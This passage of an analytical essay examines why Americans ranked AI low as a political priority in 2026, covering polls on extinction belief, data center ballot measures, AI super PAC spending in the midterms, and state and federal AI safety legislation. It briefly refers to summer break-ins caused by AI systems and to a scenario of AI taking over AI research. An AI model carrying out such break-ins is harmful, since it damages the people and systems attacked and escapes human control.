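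Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About half the survey concerned AI's ability to do AI research, which is central to the AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027". In that scenario, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and the dangers grow as progress accelerates. Three-quarters of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10% if machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Most respondents had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X.

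The forecasters' median forecast for the Gallup question was 2%. The result, averaged over several months, was about 0.6%. The figure was about 0.4% when they answered, so they expected a rise of roughly 1.6 percentage points, and the actual rise was about 0.2. A few forecast more than 5%, some of them because they thought job losses and growing concern about AI safety would make attention spike.

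People who were mostly worried about AI thus overestimated how much the public would attend to it. Grace attributed the opposite mistake to the fatalists of 2022, who thought hardly anyone could be convinced. The fatalists, however, were predicting whether people would believe a warning, not how many would put AI first. The typical respondent did expect AI to be a low priority, forecasting that 2% of Americans would name it, but the actual share was even lower.

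Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number without much thought. It also jokes that their overestimate of how many people would name AI as their top concern resembles a technologist's habit of overrating his own technology. That comparison does not quite fit the rest of the survey, because the same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the companies reached $30.4 billion.

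Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where users predict future events and revise their predictions, expected a far larger rise by January 2028. Their estimate in *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) was 19.3% on 3 October 2025, with 136 people forecasting. By 3 July 2026 it had dropped to 11.7%, with 96 forecasting. Those who argued for a lower number pointed out that technology was still below 0.5% after three years of rapid progress, and that even major issues get low scores, although people may name several.

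It is too early to judge this forecast. To reach 11.7%, technology would have to rise about twelvefold from its September 2026 level, to roughly where immigration and the general state of the economy stood that month. At 19.3%, it would have outranked every category that month except poor government. War in the Middle East rose that quickly in Gallup's figures, from below 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April. A war caused that increase, and a similar rise for AI would probably also require a striking event.

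### Voters who expect extinction

Disbelief in the danger does not seem to be enough to explain why AI ranks low among voters' priorities. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% put AI among their top two issues, while 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

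If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without putting AI in their top two, about 2% did both. Another 4% or so put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely.

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Extinction not likely, or unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Among voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone, 2 in 27 (about 7%) ranked AI among their top two issues, compared with 4 in 73 (about 5%) of other voters. That belief seems to have made voters only slightly more likely to call AI a top issue.

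Rounding makes that comparison much less exact. The published 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the published 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the share of voters who did both could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. If it was 1%, about 4% of believers ranked AI highly, compared with 6% to 7.5% of other voters. If it was 3%, 11% of believers did, compared with 3% to 5% of other voters. The Argument calls its 25% "exactly one-quarter". If that is literally true, between 6% and 9% of believers ranked AI highly.

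So the poll doesn't show whether believers rank AI higher than other people do. Regardless of rounding, though, about nine in ten believers in the poll put two other issues first.

The Argument's headline says that these voters "don't care", which overstates what the poll found. The 25% includes voters who rank AI third as well as voters who never think about it. Some may also have called extinction likely as a loose survey answer, without a firm expectation that would affect anything else. This is plausible for many of them, given the unstable estimates that Rethink Priorities and the Forecasting Research Institute collected.

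Of the 4% of voters who ranked AI highly, roughly two-thirds did not think extinction likely, though because of rounding the true share could be anywhere from just under half to about 85%. They were presumably concerned about jobs, children, data centres or something else. A rise in AI's ranking would therefore not by itself show that voters had begun to prioritise the risk of catastrophe.

### Why so few people put AI first

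More immediate problems may push AI down voters' lists of priorities, as the price of groceries did for the hypothetical Ruth. Gallup's polls show one problem displacing another in 2001, when the share of Americans who named an economic problem as the country's most important fell from 39% in early September to 20% in October, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September. Something similar happened when the coronavirus spread in 2020. The share who rated economic conditions as poor rose from 11% in the first half of March to 39% in the first half of April, yet the share who named an economic problem as the most important stayed at 13%.

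Americans in 2026 had many other problems competing with AI for their attention. *U.S. Satisfaction Drops to 18% as Republicans' Mood Sours* (Brenan, 2026) reports that in November fewer than one in five were satisfied with the direction of the country. The written comments that Rethink Priorities collected in 2023 also support the idea that other concerns crowd out AI. People who disagreed with the CAIS statement most often explained that other priorities mattered more.

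But crowding out cannot be the whole explanation. Economic problems made up 25% of Gallup's list in February 2026 and 37% in May, yet technology stayed below 0.5% in both months. When people worried less about the economy, they worried more about immigration. Competition from other issues also affects all voters, so it doesn't explain why those who expect AI to cause extinction rank it almost the same as those who don't.

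A better explanation is that the danger seems remote. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll, said AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters who do not see the effects in their own lives. Jain compared this with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to it would be unpopular, but the extent of the damage to Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court acted. Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would make AI matter in the same way.

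The same poll has some evidence for this. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where AI was already most present, according to The Argument. Opposition to data centres also fits, since they are the part of AI that can be built near people's homes. In September, 72% of adults told Quinnipiac that they would oppose one in their community. EconoTimes reported that Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac University, said the real test of whether people accept AI comes when it gets a physical location.

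Most Americans expected AI to lead to job losses, but they did not yet see even unemployment as a pressing national problem. Only 1% named it in Gallup's September poll. About a third of the Existential Risk Observatory's respondents in 2026 mentioned AI unprompted when asked about human extinction. People may know about the danger but not think of it when asked about the country's current problems.

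If remoteness is the main reason, AI's ranking could stay almost the same until a disaster and then change very quickly. The summer's break-ins are a partial test, because they were real events caused by AI systems. Technology reached only 1% in August and September, the same as in April. But most voters weren't harmed by the break-ins, which could still have been too remote to affect the ranking.

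Voters may also leave AI out because it doesn't help them choose between the parties. In July 2026, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on each of 12 subjects (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). On AI, 22% agreed with the Democrats, 23% with the Republicans and 51% with neither. The next highest share answering neither was 33%, on the budget deficit, and on most subjects it was about a quarter.

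An issue can be a priority for voters even when the parties are tied on it. Americans were split just as evenly on economic policy, at 37% and 36%, yet the economy was the most common subject when Daniller and colleagues asked registered voters to name one issue that candidates for Congress should discuss. Economic answers made up 29% of responses, while AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear among the main ones. AI differs from the economy in that half the public sided with neither party. A voter who wants strict rules has little reason to base her vote on AI if she thinks neither party offers them.

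However, AI's low salience could easily be the reason people see no party to agree with, since politicians seldom take clear positions on subjects that voters rarely mention. The lack of such a party would also explain voting better than it would explain answers to Gallup's question, which does not mention parties. The most common answer to that question is poor government, a complaint that people often direct at both parties.

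Finally, people may not rank AI highly because they see no remedy. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, felt powerless, and in the poll that Gizmodo described, nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan. But believing there is no plan could just as well make people angrier and more likely to raise the subject. Most Americans also support specific remedies, including safety standards and slower development, when a pollster describes them. A pollster could test this explanation by describing a workable plan to a randomly chosen half of a sample, then asking everyone to name the most important problem. Without such a test, this explanation has the least support of the four, and crowding out and remoteness have the most.

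## What public concern changed in elections and in law

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calls AI policy "a total nonfactor" in the 2024 US presidential election. By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, candidates were running ads about AI data centers, dozens of towns were voting on whether to let developers build them, and political groups were spending tens of millions of dollars of AI money on congressional races. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape key races.

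A public wholly indifferent to AI would not have produced such a campaign, but very little of the campaign was about extinction. The few laws that deal with catastrophic risk came from state legislatures, and there is little sign that they passed because of pressure from voters.

### How much AI weighed with voters

Exit polls survey people who have just voted, so they leave out people who say they will vote and then don't. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters said AI and data centers were crucial to their choice for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, a total of 56%. Far more voters gave one of those two answers about government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also described data centers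 as a major factor for over half of voters. The two networks have shared an exit poll in recent elections, so this is probably the same finding reported twice.

In a separate Associated Press poll, about a quarter of voters called AI data centers a crucial issue. When asked for the single most important issue facing the country, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

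An experiment just before the election suggests that questions like NBC's inflate an issue's reported influence on votes. The polling firm TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters in a poll paid for by OpenAI. It asked a randomly chosen half how much the candidates' positions on data centers had affected their choice, and 57% answered "some" or "a lot". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and followed up only with those who said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points between halves of that size, so nearly all of the 24-point gap must come from the wording. People seem more willing to say an issue affected their vote when the question assumes it did.

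OpenAI had an interest in showing that few people vote on data centers, but a sponsor cannot easily rig a comparison between random halves of a sample. If NBC's question inflated its result by the same proportion, the adjusted figure would be about 32% instead of 56%, still a large minority.

| Question | Poll | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucial or major factor in vote | NBC exit poll | AI and data centers | 56% |
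| Crucial factor in vote | AP Voter Poll | AI data centers | About 25% |
| Influenced vote, asked directly | TrueDot, October | Data centers | 57% |
| Influenced vote, after a yes-or-no question | TrueDot, October | Data centers | 33% |
| Most important issue in vote | TrueDot, October | Data centers | 3% |
| Most important issue facing the country | NBC, October | AI data centers | 3% |
| What drove vote | Cygnal, after the election | AI | 1% |

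The last figure comes from Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes him calling AI "literally the bottom option". But when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. These answers fit the hypothetical Ruth, who wants AI companies to test their systems but votes on grocery prices.

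None of these questions separates fear of catastrophe from other concerns about AI. A voter who feared extinction and one who was angry about a data center's water use could both have called AI a crucial factor. TrueDot's respondents worried mostly about the second kind of harm. Asked what worried them about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Another 15% chose harms from AI itself, but some of them must have been worried about jobs or deepfakes.

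### Data centers

Opposition to data centers grew fast. In August, Levy (2026) wrote in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* that few people had heard of a data center two years earlier. In May, Jones (2026) reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their area, and 48% of all those polled were strongly opposed. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), which repeated the same question, the share who opposed a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

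On 3 November, voters in ten states decided local measures to ban, pause or restrict data centers. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 measures and found that the side favouring restrictions won all but one. Lundry, who ran a separate tracker, counted 46 wins in 47 measures, with a median vote of about 77% for restriction. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn the rezoning.

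These margins overstate national opposition. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, and the 47 contests drew only about 260,000 votes, compared with more than 100 million in a national midterm. But national polls found opposition almost as lopsided. In the CBS exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans.

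Opposition to data centers was strongest when the project was specific or close to home. Restrictions won an average of 79% of the vote when the question was about a specific project, 71% when it was a ban above a certain size, and 51% when it was about general planning procedures that did not mention data centers. Restriction lost in only one place in Lundry's count: Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of the 430 voters rejected a measure requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters found a similar pattern. They split 40% to 40% over data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

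This supports the explanation that AI catastrophe ranks low with voters because it seems remote. If remoteness matters even between a person's state and their own town, it probably matters far more for a danger nobody has yet seen. Another explanation is that people will always oppose a large building next door, whatever it contains. Both could be true, but if the second is, opposition to data centers is a poor guide to how people would react if the risk of extinction came to seem immediate.

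Voters can also oppose data centers without wanting AI to slow down. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. In the same group, 29% would support a data center within ten miles of their home and 40% would oppose one. Even so, a town that refuses a data center may make AI development slightly slower and more expensive.

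### Whether data centers changed who won

Several Democrats who campaigned against data centers won important races. Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat in Ohio by about five points after running ads that called Jon Husted, the Republican incumbent, "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after urging her opponent, Greg Abbott, to impose a moratorium on data centers (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). James Talarico, who wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, won a Senate seat. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans all had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

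It is much harder to show that the issue won Democrats votes. CBS found that most people who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but that would have happened even if nobody had voted on the issue. If 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans all voted for their own party, the exit poll's figures imply that 87 of the Democrats and 62 of the Republicans would oppose a local data center. Democratic voters would then make up 58% of the 149 opponents. CBS also found that Republicans mostly voted for Republican candidates, even though most of them did not want a data center nearby.

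NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that voters in contested areas favoured Democrats over Republicans on AI data centers by 21 points. The advocacy group Climate Power publicised the poll. A party can also lead on an issue without gaining votes from it.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the issue mattered because 3% of respondents in NBC's October poll put data centers first, when nobody would have in 2024. The strongest evidence against this, which the article also reports, is that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. That comparison is weak, because the message could have helped them and still appeared harmful. Candidates in both parties may have opposed data centers, leaving voters little to choose between on the issue,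 or Democrats in harder races may have been more willing to try the message. Republicans were also unpopular on almost every subject in 2026 and lost nearly everywhere, so their losses where data centers were an issue may not have been due to that issue.

At the *Newsweek* webinar that Mills reported on, Andrew Mamo, who had advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, explained voters' mood more broadly. "They weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI", he said. He said they felt that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. That feeling is closer to the pessimists' worry than concern about electricity bills is, but a politician could respond to it without doing anything about superintelligence.

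### Money from the AI industry

Companies and investors on both sides of the debate over AI regulation funded super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen, who called fear of AI a moral panic in 2023, and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. Public First, which is unrelated to the London polling firm of that name, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

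AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, but their record in November was poor. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost.

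That last detail makes it hard to conclude that voters were judging AI policy. If they had punished candidates for taking money from opponents of regulation, Republicans backed by supporters of regulation should have done better. The simpler explanation is that 2026 was a bad year for Republicans. Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

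Win rates are no more informative, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network. Fairshake's spokesman put its success rate at about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats.

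The networks' own choices may be better evidence of public opinion than the results. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported at the end of October that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. By then only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October, and Stan reports that it ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. With that much left, the group had probably concluded that more ads would not help, or that its support could hurt a candidate. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

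### The race for New York's 12th district

By the end of June, the two networks had fought each other directly in only one race, according to Fortune (2026). That race was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat.

One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state assembly member and former computer engineer. He had co-written the RAISE Act, which set safety requirements for companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and a version of it became state law in 2025. Newsday (2026) reports that the legislation angered Leading the Future, which spent more than $8.1 million on ads against him. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* recounts how the attack led groups with links to Anthropic to come in on his side.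 Public First spent about $15 million to support him. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries that year, including $21.3 million on Bores alone.

Bores lost the primary on 23 June. With 85% of the votes counted, he had 35% to Micah Lasher's 39%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). President Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg and the lawyer George Conway were among those further behind. In his concession speech, Bores said powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example" (quoted in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*).

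Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so his win was not a clear success for opponents of regulation. Voters who wanted strict rules could pick either man, so the result does not measure support for such rules. Lasher had Nadler's backing too, which may have mattered more in that district than AI. Leading the Future's money does not easily explain the four-point gap either, since Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side.

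The ads may even have helped Bores. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) describes his popularity as surging after the industry targeted him. Bores said the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI". A candidate who lost has reason to say this, and without polls from before and after the ads, it is impossible to tell how many votes they won or lost him.

Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, told Fortune that Bores's backers had wanted to say they had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion", but he was not elected. If Leading the Future meant to scare other politicians away from AI regulation, it did not clearly succeed. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported no sign that later candidates would avoid supporting AI safety, and by December members of Congress had proposed several strict bills.

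### What lawmakers do with popular, low-priority demands

Political scientists use the term "policy responsiveness" for the degree to which laws and government decisions follow public opinion. Paul Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) reviewed 30 studies of it. Public opinion had some effect on policy in about three-quarters of the cases where researchers measured that effect, and the effect was stronger on salient issues. The usual explanation is that legislators may lose the next election if they ignore voters on a subject voters care about, but risk very little on a subject voters rarely think about, even if 80% of them disagree.

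Burstein later argued in *Why Estimates of the Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy Are Too High* (2006) that such studies overstate the public's influence on policy. Pollsters mostly ask about prominent issues, so researchers have mostly studied the issues on which politicians are most likely to listen to the public.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page were more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), concluding that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but mainly when richer people want them too. They took 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, recorded whether the government adopted each one within four years, and compared the outcomes with the preferences of middle-income people, people near the top of the income range and organised interest groups. Middle-income opinion predicted the outcomes when considered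 alone, but its separate effect fell almost to zero once they accounted for the other two groups.

Critics doubted that the data could separate the two income groups so cleanly. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the same proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) used simulations to show that the original method could make middle-class influence look negligible when it was not. These replies weaken the claim that only the rich influence policy, but they do not show that popular policies usually become law.

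In Gilens and Page's study, even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it within four years only about 43% of the time. Critics of the study did not dispute this figure. A few people can stop a bill at many points in the American system, so a majority that wants to keep things as they are has a great advantage over one that wants to change them. Gallup found 80% support for AI safety rules in 2025. By this rough standard, the chance of a matching federal law by 2029 would be below 50%, even without considering AI's low salience or the industry's money. The absence of such a law in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the public does not care.

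It is unclear whether the rich want looser rules on AI than everyone else. College graduates were more likely than others to tell YouGov they were unconcerned about extinction, but education is only a rough stand-in for income, and people can want rules without expecting extinction.

Congressional staff had little reason to think that voters would punish inaction. In the Punchbowl News survey, only 6% of senior staff (7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans) expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% chose the cost of living and 74% the economy. Their view was consistent with The Argument's poll, in which 6% of registered voters put AI among their top two issues. Some staff may have missed how angry voters were about electricity for data centers, though 19% of Republican staff and 8% of Democratic staff chose energy.

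Together, these studies predict that a popular but low-priority demand will lead to partial laws that pass slowly, that organised groups will strongly influence the details, and that politicians will avoid openly opposing what most people want. They also predict a faster response on any part of the subject that becomes a prominent public concern, as data centers did.

### Laws on catastrophic risk

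By McGuire's count, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025. The bills ranged from disclosure rules to moratoriums on data centers, and very few concerned catastrophe.

Gavin Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 in September 2024 is the clearest case of a politician rejecting a bill on catastrophic risk that had majority support, at least in the polls with fairer wording. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He did not appeal to public opinion. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress.

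Newsom could not run for governor again, and few Californians had firm views on the bill, so he had little to fear from voters and a good deal to lose by alienating an important industry. His stated objections may also have been sincere. Majority support was not enough to prevent a veto, but because all of these reasons favored one, the case doesn't show which was decisive.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Scott Wiener also wrote. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out two parts of SB 1047 that large majorities had supported in AIPI's poll, the requirement for emergency shutdown capabilities and liability for catastrophic harm. Lawmakers following public opinion would have had no reason to drop them, so opinion did not determine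 what the law required. Its content owes more to a panel of experts whom Newsom appointed after the veto, and to what the industry would accept (Anthropic endorsed the bill). Public support may still have helped keep the issue on the agenda after the veto.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. She presented it as a response to the federal government's failure to act.

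The US House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The margin exaggerates how much senators agreed, so the vote may be a smaller victory for the public than it seems. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, and then withdrew from it. Once the provision was bound to fail, even Cruz voted to remove it.

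Blackburn said she wanted to protect children, musicians and other artists. Her state had already passed a law to protect artists' voices and likenesses. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected to losing their powers. These causes are popular, so public opinion probably made the moratorium harder to defend. Still, concern about extinction played little part, and the senators stopped a change instead of making one, which is easier according to Gilens and Page's data. The victory was also temporary. The national framework the White House released in March 2026 again focused on overriding state laws, though it supported federal child safety measures.

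Congress had passed no law regulating the most capable AI models by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is looser because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

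The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act are closer to what majorities tell pollsters they want than anything the states have enacted. None of the three proposals has passed so far, but public indifference is not the only possible explanation. The proposals were recent, the president opposed strict regulation, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and only a few percent of bills introduced in Congress become law. The Democrats who won in November do not take their seats until January 2027, so the record through December cannot show what the election changed. A better test will be whether the new majority spends time on these bills or on the cost of living. McGuire expects AI to be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, mainly because job losses and other disruptions will have affected voters personally. If that happens, the research on salience implies that Congress would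 find it much harder to put off acting.

### Signs that politicians were responding

Politicians' public statements changed sooner than federal law did. Donald Trump's statements on AI went back and forth in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, the *Washington Examiner* reported. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. By 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he was telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that he opposed "any form of robust regulation".

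A president following the polls might well have softened his language around an election in which most voters wanted guardrails, then rejected strict rules once it was over. But the summer's break-ins and the warnings from AI executives could have had the same effect without pressure from voters. He did not change his position on data centers, where the polls were worst for his party, despite strong and salient opposition. Levy reported that he said in August that as a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" one, because of the jobs and taxes.

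In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than Trump when they introduced their bill for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. The bill shows that at least two elected politicians thought they could safely take a position held by a small group of pessimists three years earlier. In November, Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

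Other Democrats promised investigations after the election. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Senator Ed Markey's joke that technology executives would need to plant forests to supply the paper for their subpoenas. The data center votes had evidently encouraged him, which suggests how anger over a visible harm could lead to scrutiny of less visible ones. But politicians could equally satisfy that anger by making data centers pay for their own electricity, without regulating the AI models.

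YouGov had also found growing concern about AI in Britain. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes a possible tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, one of the pessimists' central fears. Burnham planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement on human oversight. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a British AI bill, but he indicated that international principles should come first.
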